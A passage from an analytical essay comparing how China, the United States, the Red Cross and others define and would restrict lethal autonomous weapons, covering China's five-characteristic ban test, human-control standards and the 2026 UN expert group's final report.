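The line between equipment and people is easier to draw, because software that searches for warships needs a different target profile from software that searches for human bodies. It is also the only one of China's distinctions with support from the other side of the debate. The Red Cross wants a ban on weapons whose target profile "represents one or more persons", and ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) repeated the call after the Review Conference. The Pentagon draws a similar line. Its 2012 directive let supervised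 weapons defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden attacks but did not let them select people as targets. According to Breaking Defense, the 2023 version waives a review by senior officials for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, if they fire at equipment and not people.

None of these distinctions entered paragraph 25, which defines the weapons by capability, regardless of purpose. China accepted that test when it joined the consensus. It can still ask for the distinctions in the rules that come after the definition. The Pentagon takes this approach to defensive weapons, counting them as autonomous but placing fewer restrictions on them.

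### Five systems

The table applies each definition to five systems. The entries are inferences from the definitions' wording, not rulings by any government or the Red Cross.

| System | China, 2022 | United States, 2023 | Red Cross, 2021 | Expert group, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea mine that a passing ship sets off | Unclear: perhaps "automatic" | No: the directive leaves out mines | Yes | Unclear: does it "identify" a ship? |
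| Ship's close-in defence gun in automatic mode | Yes, unless it is merely "automatic"; defensive, against equipment | Yes, as operator-supervised | Yes | Yes |
| Loitering munition that hunts radars | Yes, against equipment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Drone that loses its link after the operator has locked it on to a truck | Unclear: autonomous only in the last step | No: semi-autonomous | No | No, if it keeps to that truck |
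| Software that recommends targets to an officer | No: it has no payload | No | No | Not alone, but perhaps as a component |

The expert group's description might exclude a simple sea mine that reacts to any large steel hull, because such a mine hardly identifies anything. It would probably include a more modern mine that compares engine sounds to tell a warship from a ferry, although that mine is safer for civilians. The Red Cross definition covers both types.

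A close-in gun detects an incoming missile, tracks it and fires faster than a crew could react, while someone stands by to switch it off. It is mainly used to shoot down missiles, but it can also hit a crewed aircraft, so it meets the capability test. No major navy would give up such guns, so any instrument that covers them will have to permit them.

All four definitions cover loitering munitions that circle over an area until they detect a radar signal and then dive at its source. Israel's Harpy is the best-known example. Its operators choose the area and the type of target, and the munition finds the specific radar. If China and the United States ever discuss a shared limit, these weapons are the safest starting point, because both sides would at least be talking about the same thing.

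The truck drone is harder to classify. Under the American definition, it stays semi-autonomous only if it does not pick a new target. The Department of Defense's 2012 directive barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms that had lost contact from selecting targets an authorised operator had not already selected. If the truck disappears under trees and the software turns to another vehicle, the drone has become an autonomous weapon in mid-flight. Paragraph 25 is less clear about such a drone. Its main test concerns what a system can do, while its exemption concerns what people chose in a particular attack, so both apply to a drone whose software could switch trucks but does not.

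Software that recommends targets falls outside all four definitions as long as an officer approves each recommendation, even within seconds. The looser phrase "operating together" might still cover such software as a component of a weapon that can also fire without approval. EJIL: Talk! warns that armies might then have to conduct weapon reviews of software that is not itself a weapon.

### Where China and the United States agree

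The two governments agreed most clearly on keeping the word "lethal". Israel and Russia joined them against most other states, and they largely got their way. Because the expert group must also draft the next text by consensus, that text will almost certainly still cover only weapons that can kill. This limit harms the aims of treaty supporters less than they feared, provided that "lethal" continues to mean capable of killing. If either government adopts the narrower reading, the rules could exclude drones built to attack vehicles and radars, which include many of the weapons that a war over Taiwan would involve.

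The United States and China also both treat a weapon as autonomous even when a person can stop it. The US definition includes operator-supervised weapons, and China's "acceptable" systems include highly autonomous ones that people can suspend at any time. An instrument could therefore cover supervised weapons without either government changing its own terminology. China's five characteristics would restrict which of the covered weapons the instrument bans, and the two sides' texts are much further apart on that question.

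## What China would ban and what others would ban

China would ban an autonomous weapon only if it meets five conditions at once: it can kill, works without human control from start to finish, cannot be stopped, attacks indiscriminately, and can teach itself to do things nobody expected. The Red Cross and Stop Killer Robots would ban far more, especially weapons that target people. The United States and several allies have also drafted prohibitions, but they declared in the same draft that it creates no new legal obligations.

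### The five characteristics

In its 2022 working paper, China gave the "unacceptable" systems that it would ban five basic characteristics:

1. Lethality: the weapon has enough payload, and the means, to kill.
2. Autonomy: nobody intervenes in or controls the weapon at any point while it carries out its task.
3. Impossibility of termination: once the weapon has started, there is no way to end its operation.
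4. Indiscriminate killing: the weapon kills and maims whatever the conditions, the scenario or the target.
5. Evolution: the weapon learns by itself from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

China's lethality criterion excludes few weapons, since almost any armed weapon can kill. Its autonomy criterion excludes more. The American and Red Cross definitions depend on whether a person intervenes between activation and attack, while China's requires that people play no part during "the entire process of executing a task". An operator who steers a drone for ten minutes and then leaves it to find and attack targets on its own has arguably taken part in the task, so the drone would not meet China's autonomy criterion.

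China's criterion of indiscriminate killing is also harder to meet than the legal one. Under international humanitarian law, a weapon is indiscriminate if its user cannot direct it at a specific military target or cannot limit its effects as the law requires. China's criterion describes a machine that kills regardless of the target. Software that is designed to distinguish troop carriers from buses and gets one in five wrong may well be unlawful to use in a town, but it does not meet China's criterion. The evolution criterion depends on what people expected, and China does not specify whose expectations count. A weapon's behaviour may surprise the officer who launches it but not the engineers who trained it.

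The list goes back to 2018, when China used almost the same words to define all lethal autonomous weapons. *Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons* (Bode, Huelss and colleagues, 2023) reproduces that text and concludes that it sets an extremely high threshold for regulation. Under that definition, a weapon that lacked even one of the characteristics was not a lethal autonomous weapon, and the expert group could have ignored it. By 2022 the list described only the weapons that China wanted to ban, and China made a real but limited concession by accepting that the others needed some regulation.

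Acceptable systems may be highly autonomous but must be "always under human control". China explained this to mean that people can use them in a reliable and manageable way, suspend them at any time, and comply with distinction, proportionality and precaution. It asked states to restrain their own research and development, train the people who build and use the weapons, and sort the weapons into tiers with different rules. It also suggested that states share experience through case studies and workshops. But each state would choose its own measures and would not have to answer to other states for them.

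### All five, or any of them

If each characteristic is either present or absent, there are 32 possible combinations, and China's ban covers one.

Adding a stop command is probably the easiest way to avoid the ban. If a weapon had all five characteristics and an army's engineers added a receiver and some code to shut it down on order, the ban would no longer cover it, although it would attack just as indiscriminately as before. In theory, the army would still have to show that the weapon met the conditions for an acceptable system, including compliance with humanitarian law. But each state judges its own weapons, so in practice a working stop command is enough.

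The 2022 paper is not quite consistent on whether a weapon must have all five characteristics to be prohibited. Paragraph 11 introduces the list with "include but not limited to", which suggests the characteristics are examples. But paragraph 12 describes systems with "all of the five characteristics" and proposes a legal instrument to prohibit "such weapons systems".

On a generous reading, the five characteristics are warning signs. Weapons that show all of them are the clearest cases, and governments could agree to ban others too. The paper offers some support for this reading. China wrote that weapons with all five "clearly" pose humanitarian risks, which leaves room for less clear cases. It also proposed only two categories, so a weapon that fails the conditions for the acceptable one, for instance because nobody can suspend it, ought to belong in the other. Bode and colleagues also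 cite a 2021 Chinese statement in favour of an agreement not to develop fully autonomous weapons that lack "human suspension at any time". Under that statement, full autonomy and the lack of a stop command would have been enough for a ban.

The strict reading is still the more likely one. China's only proposal for a ban covers weapons with all five characteristics, and Gerald Mako, writing for the Lieber Institute, finds that China continued to require all five in the expert group through 2025. On this reading, the words "not limited to" could only narrow the ban, because a weapon would need any added characteristic as well as the original five.

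China has a good reason not to let any single characteristic suffice. An ordinary artillery shell is lethal, and nobody can control it or call it back after it is fired. A ban on every weapon without a stop command would cover most of the world's ammunition. But this only justifies requiring some combination of characteristics. Governments could start from weapons that select their own targets, which leaves out shells, and prohibit any that nobody can stop, that attack indiscriminately or that change unpredictably. Such a ban would cover far more weapons than China's.

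### Four weapons under the test

A loitering munition that hunts radars is a typical acceptable system if its operator watches its video and can recall it or destroy it in the air at any moment. It is lethal, but it has none of the other characteristics of an unacceptable system, because a person controls it and can end its mission, it targets only radars, and it does not learn.

If the enemy jams the radio link, the operator can neither follow the munition nor call it back, so it has no human control for the rest of the flight. China's paper leaves open whether "impossibility for termination" refers to a weapon's design or to its condition at a given moment. The word "impossibility" suggests the design, and the operator did have control for the first part of the task, so the munition probably still has only one of the five characteristics. Even if China counted autonomy and impossibility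 of termination as well, the munition would have only three, because it still targets only radars and does not learn.

So the paper has no category for the jammed munition. The ban does not cover it, but it is not acceptable either, because people must be able to suspend an acceptable system "at any time". An army could program the munition to crash whenever it loses the link, which would satisfy China's condition but remove the munition's protection against jamming.

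It is unclear whether a swarm with a time limit would count as impossible to terminate. An army could release fifty small drones over a stretch of road, with no link to an operator. The drones would share what their cameras see, divide the vehicles among themselves, and shut down after thirty minutes. They would be lethal, and nobody would intervene after the release. If the timer counts as a way to terminate the operation, an empty battery should count too, and then no drone could ever have this characteristic. If the timer does not count, the swarm has three of the five characteristics. The ban would not cover it in either case, because the drones look for vehicles and do not learn.

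The timer makes the swarm safer because an officer can judge what is likely to be on a road in the next half hour, but not in the next week. The ICRC wants binding limits on duration for similar reasons, but neither of China's two classes of weapon depends on how long a weapon operates.

The last example is a drone that records video on every flight. Engineers at the base use the recordings to retrain its software, then test the new version and install it before the next mission. The drone may become much better at finding targets over a few months, but it lacks evolution because it does not learn by itself and the engineers know roughly what has changed. This would be less clear if the army automated the retraining and the tests, and people only glanced at the scores.

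The evolution requirement would also miss most of the surprises that autonomous weapons are likely to cause. Software that never changes can still misjudge a scene unlike anything in its training data, such as a village under snow when all the training pictures showed summer. A commenter on the online forum post *China's position on autonomous weapons* asks how the requirement applies to AI agents with an external memory. Such agents can change their behaviour by storing notes, although their trained software stays the same.

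### Is the banned class empty?

None of these four weapons comes close to passing the test, and it is hard to think of a military that would want a weapon that did. Such a weapon would endanger its own side's troops, because it would kill regardless of the target and commanders could not call it off when those troops advanced. It would also waste ammunition on whatever it met first. A collapsing government might want a weapon of revenge, and a terrorist group might not care who died, but neither would gain anything from a weapon that changed in ways they could not foresee. A self-learning weapon is more likely to acquire all five characteristics by accident, after it stops responding to orders. A ban would do little about that, since nobody would have built such a weapon on purpose, but testing might help.

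Mako calls China's line "remarkably narrow" and argues that it leaves out a wide range of autonomous capabilities, many of which China is developing. Weapons outside the ban could still fail to tell civilians from fighters, or become unpredictable in cluttered surroundings. Mako adds that it is harder to say who is accountable for an attack when a weapon is highly but not fully autonomous. Another comment on the forum post goes further and claims that no weapon would fall under the ban except a superintelligent AI.

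The objection also has a legal version, which is harder to answer. Existing law already prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, and a weapon that kills regardless of the target is plainly one of them. No army may therefore lawfully use any weapon in China's banned class today. A treaty could still add something, such as a ban on selling these weapons, but no army would lose a weapon it may now lawfully use.

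Chinese delegates do not accept that their definition is narrow. Qiao-Franco and Bode (2023) interviewed delegates to the expert group for *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction*. According to passages quoted in *China's position on autonomous weapons*, the delegates thought that rapid advances could soon produce weapons with no human oversight, especially in advanced countries such as the United States.

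The delegates were right about the direction of technology. The Russian Molniya variant without a control antenna already attacks with no oversight after launch. But nothing known about it suggests that it kills regardless of target or learns new behaviour on its own, so China's test would leave Russia free to use it. The delegates explained why autonomy belongs on the list, but not why a weapon without oversight must also be indiscriminate and self-evolving to be banned.

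The reply also seems at odds with China's motives. Bode and colleagues find that Chinese officials worry mainly that more advanced states will use these weapons to "start a war or pursue hegemony", and suggest that China sees a ban as a way to restrain its adversaries. The cumulative test is poorly suited to that purpose, because the United States has no more reason than China to build a weapon with all five characteristics. China would want a wider ban if it feared American autonomous weapons more than it valued its own.

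A better defence is that China left the test open to revision. Its 2022 paper encourages "more specific evaluation criteria on autonomy and evolution", since the technology is still developing. If governments agreed to measure autonomy from the moment an operator loses the link, the jammed munition would count as autonomous. If evolution included any behaviour that testers had not seen, some weapons with fixed software would count as evolving. But to be banned, a weapon would still have to kill indiscriminately and be impossible to stop, and China did not ask for more specific criteria on either point. China also does not seem to have supplied the criteria it did ask for. As of early 2026, Mako had seen no new Chinese working paper in the expert group's consultations.

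On balance, the objection is sound. The class of weapons China would ban includes no known weapon and none that an army is likely to order. The invitation to refine the criteria is worth taking up, but the ban will cover almost nothing as long as a weapon must have all five characteristics to qualify.

### The blinding laser model

China's remaining argument is that narrow bans are the ones states accept. In both 2016 and 2022, it cited the Convention's 1995 Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons as a model. The protocol bans using or transferring lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. Armies may still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs and disable enemy optics, even if this sometimes blinds someone by accident, but they must take feasible precautions against it.

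States accepted these terms for several reasons. Armies had little need to blind people, and the protocol still allowed the lasers they did need. The Red Cross had spent years gathering medical evidence on the effects of blindness, and the prospect of permanently blinded young veterans repelled officers as well as the public. Cheap portable lasers would also have threatened American pilots and gunners. In September 1995 the Pentagon, which had been developing its own laser weapons, renounced those designed to blind, and the parties adopted the protocol the following month.

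China also gave something up. Earlier in 1995, the state arms company Norinco was marketing the ZM-87, a portable laser that could injure eyes from kilometres away. The 1995 ban therefore covered a small class of weapons, but at least one of them existed, which weakens the comparison with China's proposal.

The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers covers a laser even if blinding is only one of its combat functions, so a manufacturer cannot avoid the ban by giving the weapon a second use. China's test for which autonomous weapons to ban would let a manufacturer avoid the ban by adding a feature, such as a stop command.

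The protocol has no inspectors, no reporting duty and no body to investigate complaints. The ICRC nevertheless cites it as proof that preventive rules work. States could probably do without inspections because they had little to gain from cheating and systematic cheating would have been hard to hide. Doctors can recognise a laser burn on a retina, and the blinding of many pilots would be noticed.

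Nobody can tell from victims' wounds whether an operator could have stopped the drone that attacked them. This may not matter much for a weapon as unattractive as the one China would ban, since no army has a reason to cheat, but it would matter as soon as governments extended the ban to weapons that armies want.

### The Red Cross and the campaign

The ICRC proposes banning unpredictable autonomous weapons and autonomous weapons that target people directly. For all other autonomous weapons, it proposes limits on the types of target and on the area, duration, situations and scale of use.

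The July 2026 draft of the expert group's report already prohibited the use of unpredictable weapons, meaning those whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as humanitarian law requires. The draft did not include the ban on targeting people, and in August the ICRC proposed adding a paragraph that would prohibit developing or using a weapon "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or one whose target profile otherwise represents people. This wording closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 mine treaty.

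The Red Cross finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which software could attack people without a serious risk of breaking the law. Besides telling soldiers from civilians, the software would have to recognize soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender, who are also legally protected and may look to a camera much like those still fighting. The Red Cross also warns that police forces might use such weapons. ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* reports that in August the UN Secretary-General and the Red Cross president jointly described the autonomous targeting of humans by machines as a "moral red line".

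An army facing infantry attacks would object to a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because parts of a front line contain no civilians and a gun that fires at anyone approaching at night protects the army's own soldiers. This partly answers the concern about civilians, but not the concern about people who are wounded or surrendering, who are most likely to be in those places. The ban would also not cover a weapon that recognises only trucks, although such a weapon will usually kill the driver.

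The Red Cross's other proposed addition would limit autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. A tank remains a military objective wherever it is, whereas a bridge or apartment block that becomes a lawful target because of its location or how an army uses it may stop being one before the weapon arrives. This restriction was in the chair's draft of December 2025 but was gone by the following summer.

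Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) also calls for a ban on weapons that target people to be included when negotiations begin. The coalition wants "meaningful human control" over the use of force as well, and warns that diplomats are losing sight of it as they concentrate on compliance with existing law. This demand is broader than the Red Cross's two bans, because control could be inadequate even in an attack that kills no civilians and breaks no existing rule.

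### Draft Protocol VI

*Draft Protocol VI* (2022), a treaty text from Argentina and ten other states, would prohibit developing, producing, possessing, acquiring, deploying or transferring certain autonomous weapons, as well as using them. According to UNODA's list of papers, Colombia, Peru and Palestine had joined the sponsors by 2023, when the group submitted another paper proposing a protocol.

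The ban is narrow. It covers a weapon only if engineers designed it to attack outside meaningful human control and its use does not comply with humanitarian law or the dictates of public conscience. Requiring both conditions creates the same problem as China's five characteristics. A weapon that no person controls but that reliably hits only tanks would arguably escape the ban.

The next section of the article closes most of this gap by requiring each party to keep meaningful human control over any weapon with autonomy throughout the weapon's life. Such control includes operators' ability to supervise the weapon and to "deactivate, terminate, or abort" its operation. A weapon without a working stop command would therefore breach the draft protocol even if the ban did not cover it. A stop command is enough to take a weapon outside China's ban, but it is only one of several things the protocol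 requires. Compliance would depend on annual reports and consultations, again without inspections.

### The US-led draft articles

In March 2022 Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted non-binding principles and good practices. *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Anand and Puscas, 2023) compares these with rival proposals. In 2023 the same six governments submitted a text in the form of a treaty, *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems*. By 2025 the draft had eleven sponsors, including Poland and the Baltic states, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*.

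The draft articles would prohibit designing an autonomous weapon to target civilians or terrorise them, to conduct attacks that would "invariably" cause excessive civilian harm, or to conduct attacks for which commanders and operators would not be responsible. A weapon that caused excessive harm in half of its attacks would not meet the "invariably" criterion. But any one of the three criteria is enough for the prohibition to apply, whereas China's ban would cover only weapons that have all the characteristics it lists.

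Under a further paragraph, which goes beyond the three designs, states may develop autonomous weapons only if people can anticipate and control their effects as the law requires in the circumstances of use. The sponsors suggest testing, weapon reviews, limits on targets, area and duration, and mechanisms that make a weapon destroy or deactivate itself. They do not require a stop command, and they treat monitoring a weapon in flight as one of several precautions a commander may find feasible.

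On paper, the US-led draft rules out more designs than China's proposal, even though China is known for supporting a ban and the United States for opposing one. China proposes a new binding instrument, though it would cover almost no weapons, whereas Article 7 of the US-led draft states that its articles neither create any legal obligation nor permit any departure from one. The draft's prohibitions therefore restate what its sponsors think the law already requires.

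### Which weapons each proposal would ban

The table applies the four texts to the weapons discussed above. Where a text is silent, the entry is an inference from its wording.

| Weapon | China, 2022 | Red Cross, 2026 | Draft Protocol VI, 2022 | US-led draft, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar-hunting munition that its operator can recall | No ban | No ban, but limits on use | No ban | No ban |
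| The same munition under jamming | No ban, but not "acceptable" | No ban if its effects stay predictable | Breaches the duty to keep control | No ban if its effects stay predictable |
| Swarm that hunts military vehicles for thirty minutes | No ban | No ban, but limits on use | Breaches the duty to keep control | No ban |
| The same swarm hunting soldiers on foot | No ban | Ban | Breaches the duty to keep control; ban if it cannot recognise the wounded | No ban if it is reliable enough |
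| Drone that engineers retrain between missions | No ban | No ban if it is predictable and does not target people | No ban, but a new weapon review if its effects or use change | No ban |
| Drone that learns in flight, with unpredictable effects | Ban only with the other four characteristics | Ban | Breaches the duty to keep control; ban if it cannot tell civilians from fighters | Ban |
| Weapon with all five of China's characteristics | Ban | Ban | Ban | Ban |

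China and the US-led group would both permit swarms that hunt soldiers, the weapon that the Red Cross and the campaign most want to stop. They differ over drones that learn in flight. The United States has drafted wording that would ban them. China lists the same kind of unpredictable learning among the characteristics that make a weapon unacceptable, but it requires a weapon to have the other characteristics as well. If it dropped that requirement, it could accept a ban on these drones without giving up any of its stated concerns.

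The hardest case for everyone is a munition whose link to its operator is jammed. The sponsors of the draft protocol would insist that an operator can always abort the attack, which would rule out the usual response to jamming, letting the munition continue on its own. The Red Cross would let an army use the munition within limits that people set before launch, such as a small area, a short time and only radars as targets. Chinese and American officials use different words when they discuss whether such limits amount to human control.

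## Human control and human judgment

China wants the word "control" in any international text on autonomous weapons, and the United States has tried to keep it out. But their choice of words is a poor guide to how much either government would require of its army. In September 2026 China's delegate asked the expert group to cut or soften most of the measures that would have made human control concrete. The Pentagon's policy uses the word "judgment" but includes some similar measures.

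### Four kinds of control

Suppose an officer sends an armed drone to look for missile launchers in a forest. Human control over the drone could mean at least four things:

1. Approval: the drone finds a launcher, sends a picture and waits for the officer to order the attack.
2. Veto: the drone reports the launcher and attacks after, say, ten seconds unless the officer objects.
3. Stop command: the officer can call the drone off at any time, but it does not report its targets first.
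4. Prior limits: the officer fixes the area, the time and the kind of target before launch, and the drone then works alone.

A drone that waits for approval is not an autonomous weapon, because a person intervenes before it attacks. Jamming the drone's radio link prevents an operator from approving an attack, vetoing it or ordering the drone to stop, but it does not disable limits set in advance.

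In its 2022 working paper, China wrote that acceptable systems are "always under human control" and explained that people can suspend them "at any time". It can't have meant that a person must approve each attack, because it allowed these systems a high degree of autonomy and described the main purpose of autonomy as reducing dependence on people. Nor did it clearly require a veto, though "always" might suggest one. A veto requires someone to be watching, and China asked only for the power to suspend a weapon, which an officer can have without seeing what the weapon is about to hit. China also wanted "necessary human-machine interaction" throughout a weapon's life, without specifying what was necessary, and rules that vary with the situation. It did not ask for limits on area or duration, and it clearly required a stop command but not approval or a veto.

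China's phrase does not mean the same thing as "meaningful human control", the standard that treaty campaigners want. The 2022 paper does not use that term, and Chinese diplomats dismissed it in 2016 as too vague. It is also a stricter standard. Bruun and colleagues explain that it implies constant, analytical decision-making by a person, and a stop command that nobody uses involves no decisions.

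### The American standard

Directive 3000.09 requires weapon designs that allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate", and the judgment may come well before the attack. An officer who studies a forest, concludes that no civilians are there and launches a drone for an hour has exercised judgment, even if nobody can contact the drone afterwards.

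Testing and review requirements give this loose phrase some force. Testers must show, in realistic conditions and against an enemy who adapts, that the weapon works as its users expect. It must finish its attacks within the time and area that its commander intended, or else break off or get further input from an operator. Engineers must test it again after they change it. Three senior officials, including the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, review most new kinds of autonomous weapon before development starts, and a similar panel reviews them again before troops receive them. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews if the military need is urgent. American forces therefore already operate under some limits set in advance, although the commander chooses those limits and the Pentagon checks its own compliance.

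These rules may not last. According to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), a Xinhua article relaying a Washington Post report, President Trump ordered the Pentagon in June 2026 to update the directive within 90 days. By late September, when the 90 days were up or nearly up, the Pentagon had not published a new version. The 2023 text was still the published policy when American delegates attended the expert group's last session in Geneva.

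*The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* (Varella, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the US delegation refused to accept "human control" in the expert group's text and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Good faith depends on what a commander honestly believed, and care on how conscientiously the commander acted. Neither depends on what the weapon can do. Many delegations objected that the phrase was too weak to protect civilians. Pakistan's delegate developed this objection in September, pointing out that care is a standard of conduct while capacity is an ability to act. If care is enough, a diligent commander meets the requirement even when using a weapon that nobody could restrain.

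The American wording has a basis in law, under which commanders are judged by what they could reasonably have known at the time. But that rule is for deciding whether to blame someone after an attack, and the expert group was trying to write rules for what armies should do beforehand.

Varella connects the American refusal to a dispute a few weeks earlier, when the Pentagon pressed the AI company Anthropic to loosen terms of use that ruled out fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic declined, and its competitor OpenAI then reached an agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI's contract reportedly bars the use of its system to direct autonomous weapons independently wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy "requires human control". It is unclear how much this clause prevents, because Directive 3000.09 requires human judgment rather than human control, and the Pentagon can rewrite its policy.

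### The chair's compromise

Robert in den Bosch, who chaired the expert group, tried to reconcile the two terms with the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Most states endorsed it in 2025 because it contained both words, according to Bruun and colleagues, and most agreed that the amount of control needed depends on the circumstances. For example, a ship shooting down missiles over open sea needs less human involvement than a drone searching a town.

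The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 described human judgement and control as "needed" to keep the use of these weapons lawful. Under the measures it listed, weapons should operate under a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations. States should restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. A weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention, and people should be able to deactivate it in time, or it should be able to destroy or disable itself.

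States disagreed about whether the law already required human judgment and control. Austria, Pakistan and the Red Cross argued that both are implicit in humanitarian law, while the United States regarded them as useful guidance on how to comply with it. India and Israel had reservations about the term, partly because they did not know whether it applied to design and deployment as well as use. If the requirement is already law, it binds American and Chinese forces now, whatever happens to the treaty talks, but if it is only guidance, a state can ignore it as long as its attacks turn out to be lawful.

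In the December 2025 draft, the phrase moved from the part restating existing law to the part with obligations specific to these weapons. Acheson reports that the chair explained the change to observers in January. The move was a concession to the American view, but it also suited governments that want a new rule.

The Red Cross gave the most convincing account of the law in September. Its delegate told the expert group that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a particular attack, but does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself. Nobody can weigh civilian harm against military advantage without some idea of what the weapon will hit, so every army's existing duties require some control. This reasoning does not establish which of the four kinds of control an army should use. Denmark took a similar view, and conceded that humanitarian law contains no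 explicit rule on the subject.

### What states asked for in the last week

The expert group held its final session from 31 August to 4 September 2026. A machine transcript of one debate, United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), records a dispute over the chair's change from "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment". "Human" applied to both nouns in the old phrase, but the new one allows control that is not human. Pakistan's delegate warned that the new wording invited the idea of a machine controlling itself. Israel welcomed the change because the old phrase led people to assume ongoing control over the weapon. The United Kingdom also supported it, arguing that human control is only one of several kinds that armed forces use.

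Ireland wanted people to remain able to act on their judgment throughout a weapon's operation. Singapore replied that nobody could intervene in the few seconds that air defence allows. Finland added that every weapon passes a point after which no one can call it back, and that onboard software might still be able to abort the attack. Norway, which broadly favoured the Irish text, denied that the text meant constant control. On Norway's reading, people must be able to apply a new judgment whenever the law requires one, for example because circumstances have changed. A drone without a radio link could then lawfully fly only where, and for as long as, nothing important was likely to change, which would work much like a time limit.

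Delegations also disagreed about whether states could choose among the listed measures. Israel, South Korea and the United States regarded the list as a set of examples for states to use where appropriate. The Red Cross wanted every measure to apply to every autonomous weapon, and pointed out that the list set no thresholds, such as a maximum area or flight time. The chair chose an opening phrase that Norway described as making the measures neither mandatory nor optional.

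China's delegate called human control the core of the passage, treated judgment as part of control, and supported going back to the old word order. On the measures themselves the delegate asked for much less:

- China wanted to delete the second half of the clause on legal assessment by a human, because legal obligations are each country's internal affair and cannot have a uniform standard. In the December wording, that half tied the assessment to how the weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets, and also asked for due regard for ethics.
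- It found the limits on scale, duration and area too restrictive and wanted to keep only the types of target.
- It feared that the clause on changes to a weapon's mission would lead to constant human control and exclude authorisation given in advance.
- Instead of an ability to deactivate every weapon, it proposed that developers build in deactivation and self-destruction "as needed", since some small weapons already shut themselves down when they lose their link.

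The last proposal is a realistic answer to jamming, and it would let China classify the jammed munition, which fitted neither of its 2022 categories. But a weapon's ability to switch itself off does not let people suspend it at any time, and "as needed" lets each state decide that a particular weapon doesn't need this feature. China also supported a sentence clarifying that control does not have to be constant, which is hard to reconcile with "always under human control".

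This was a bargaining position in a negotiation over one draft, and China might eventually accept more. It is still the most detailed statement on human control that a Chinese official is known to have made, and it leaves little of the 2022 standard in place. China would require an army to choose the types of target beforehand and to install a shut-off where the army thinks one necessary. The Pentagon's directive goes further on prior limits by restricting the weapon to the time and area that the commander intended. The PLA's internal rules for its own commanders may be stricter than what China's diplomats want in a treaty.

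The following week, Russia also told the parties that human control was important and that each state should choose its own forms and methods of control. China's requests would have led to much the same result.

### The last night

On 3 September the chair circulated a new draft that dropped one of the prohibitions, a paragraph on making, acquiring and transferring weapons that no army could use lawfully. According to that day's United Nations transcript, he explained that some delegations rejected the word "shall" and that "should" would have weakened existing duties. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the removal. Switzerland described the remaining text as a minimum and warned against diluting it further. The American delegate praised the overall approach and called the remaining work of stating the law accurately "a technical exercise".

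On the final day of the talks, US and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text, according to *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), the Indian news agency IANS's account of Washington Post reporting. The UN had switched off its cameras, and officials had asked civil society observers to leave. The US and Russia each had about ten legal experts, nearly double the number many other countries sent, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes. The Post relied on documents and three people familiar with the talks. Neither government answered its questions.

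The group adopted the report in the early hours of 5 September, officially still 4 September because the chair had stopped the clock. The table draws on the drafts, the Post's account and Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

| Subject | Draft before the final session | Adopted report | China's stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | "human judgement and control" | "control and human judgment" | Preferred the draft |
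| Applicable law | International law, especially humanitarian law | Narrower: the law that applies in armed conflict | Supported a sentence with the draft's wording |
| Human review of targets chosen by AI | Required | Deleted | Had asked to cut part of what is probably the same clause |
| Ethical considerations | Required | Deleted | The same cut would probably have removed them |
| Predictability and reliability | Required | Deleted | Not known; its 2022 paper wants acceptable systems to be "reliable" |
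| Traceability and explainability | Required | Deleted | Not known |
| Design and development | Mentioned | Deleted | Not known; its own clause on deactivation was about development |

None of the available accounts names China among the delegations that pressed for the deletions on the last day, but China had asked for similar cuts on human review and ethics earlier in the week. Tan's article for Xinhua lists the deletions and attributes them to the United States and Russia, but does not mention China's requests. China's request on ethics also conflicted with its 2022 paper, which suggested that governments might make ethical norms a priority.

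The loss of human review probably matters most. On the first day of its war with Iran, the US military picked out almost 1,000 targets with the help of a chatbot made by Anthropic, according to Post reporting cited by IANS. One team checking them one at a time that day would have had about a minute and a half for each. A requirement to review every target would therefore slow an army down considerably or require many more reviewers, and both great powers have a reason to avoid that.

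The deletion of predictability and reliability is a smaller change than it sounds. The December 2025 draft also omitted the two words. Some participants in an informal consultation complained in January, and the words were back in the draft by July. Humanitarian law already forbids attacks whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires, and the adopted report still restricts weapons that cannot comply with that law. It also calls for users to be able to understand a weapon's anticipated effects. The deletion removed a requirement on the weapon itself, which would have mattered most for software that usually works but occasionally fails in ways its engineers cannot explain.

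The United States asks for much the same thing at home. According to the Post, several provisions of Directive 3000.09 resemble the deleted passages, and the directive's testing rules in effect require weapons to behave predictably. American lawyers may have objected only to presenting Pentagon policy as international law, which would fit their delegate's remark about stating the law accurately. Less generously, the delegation may not have wanted to commit abroad to standards that the June order might lead the Pentagon to drop. The new directive, once published, should show which explanation is closer to the truth.

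Human Rights Watch considers the report significantly weaker than the draft but still a sufficient basis for negotiations, because it keeps the requirement of human control and judgment. Governments already read that requirement differently. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye said before the adoption that day that the phrase creates no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law and does not require constant direct control. It added that weapons may act autonomously within mission parameters that a person has authorised.

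### What an outsider could observe

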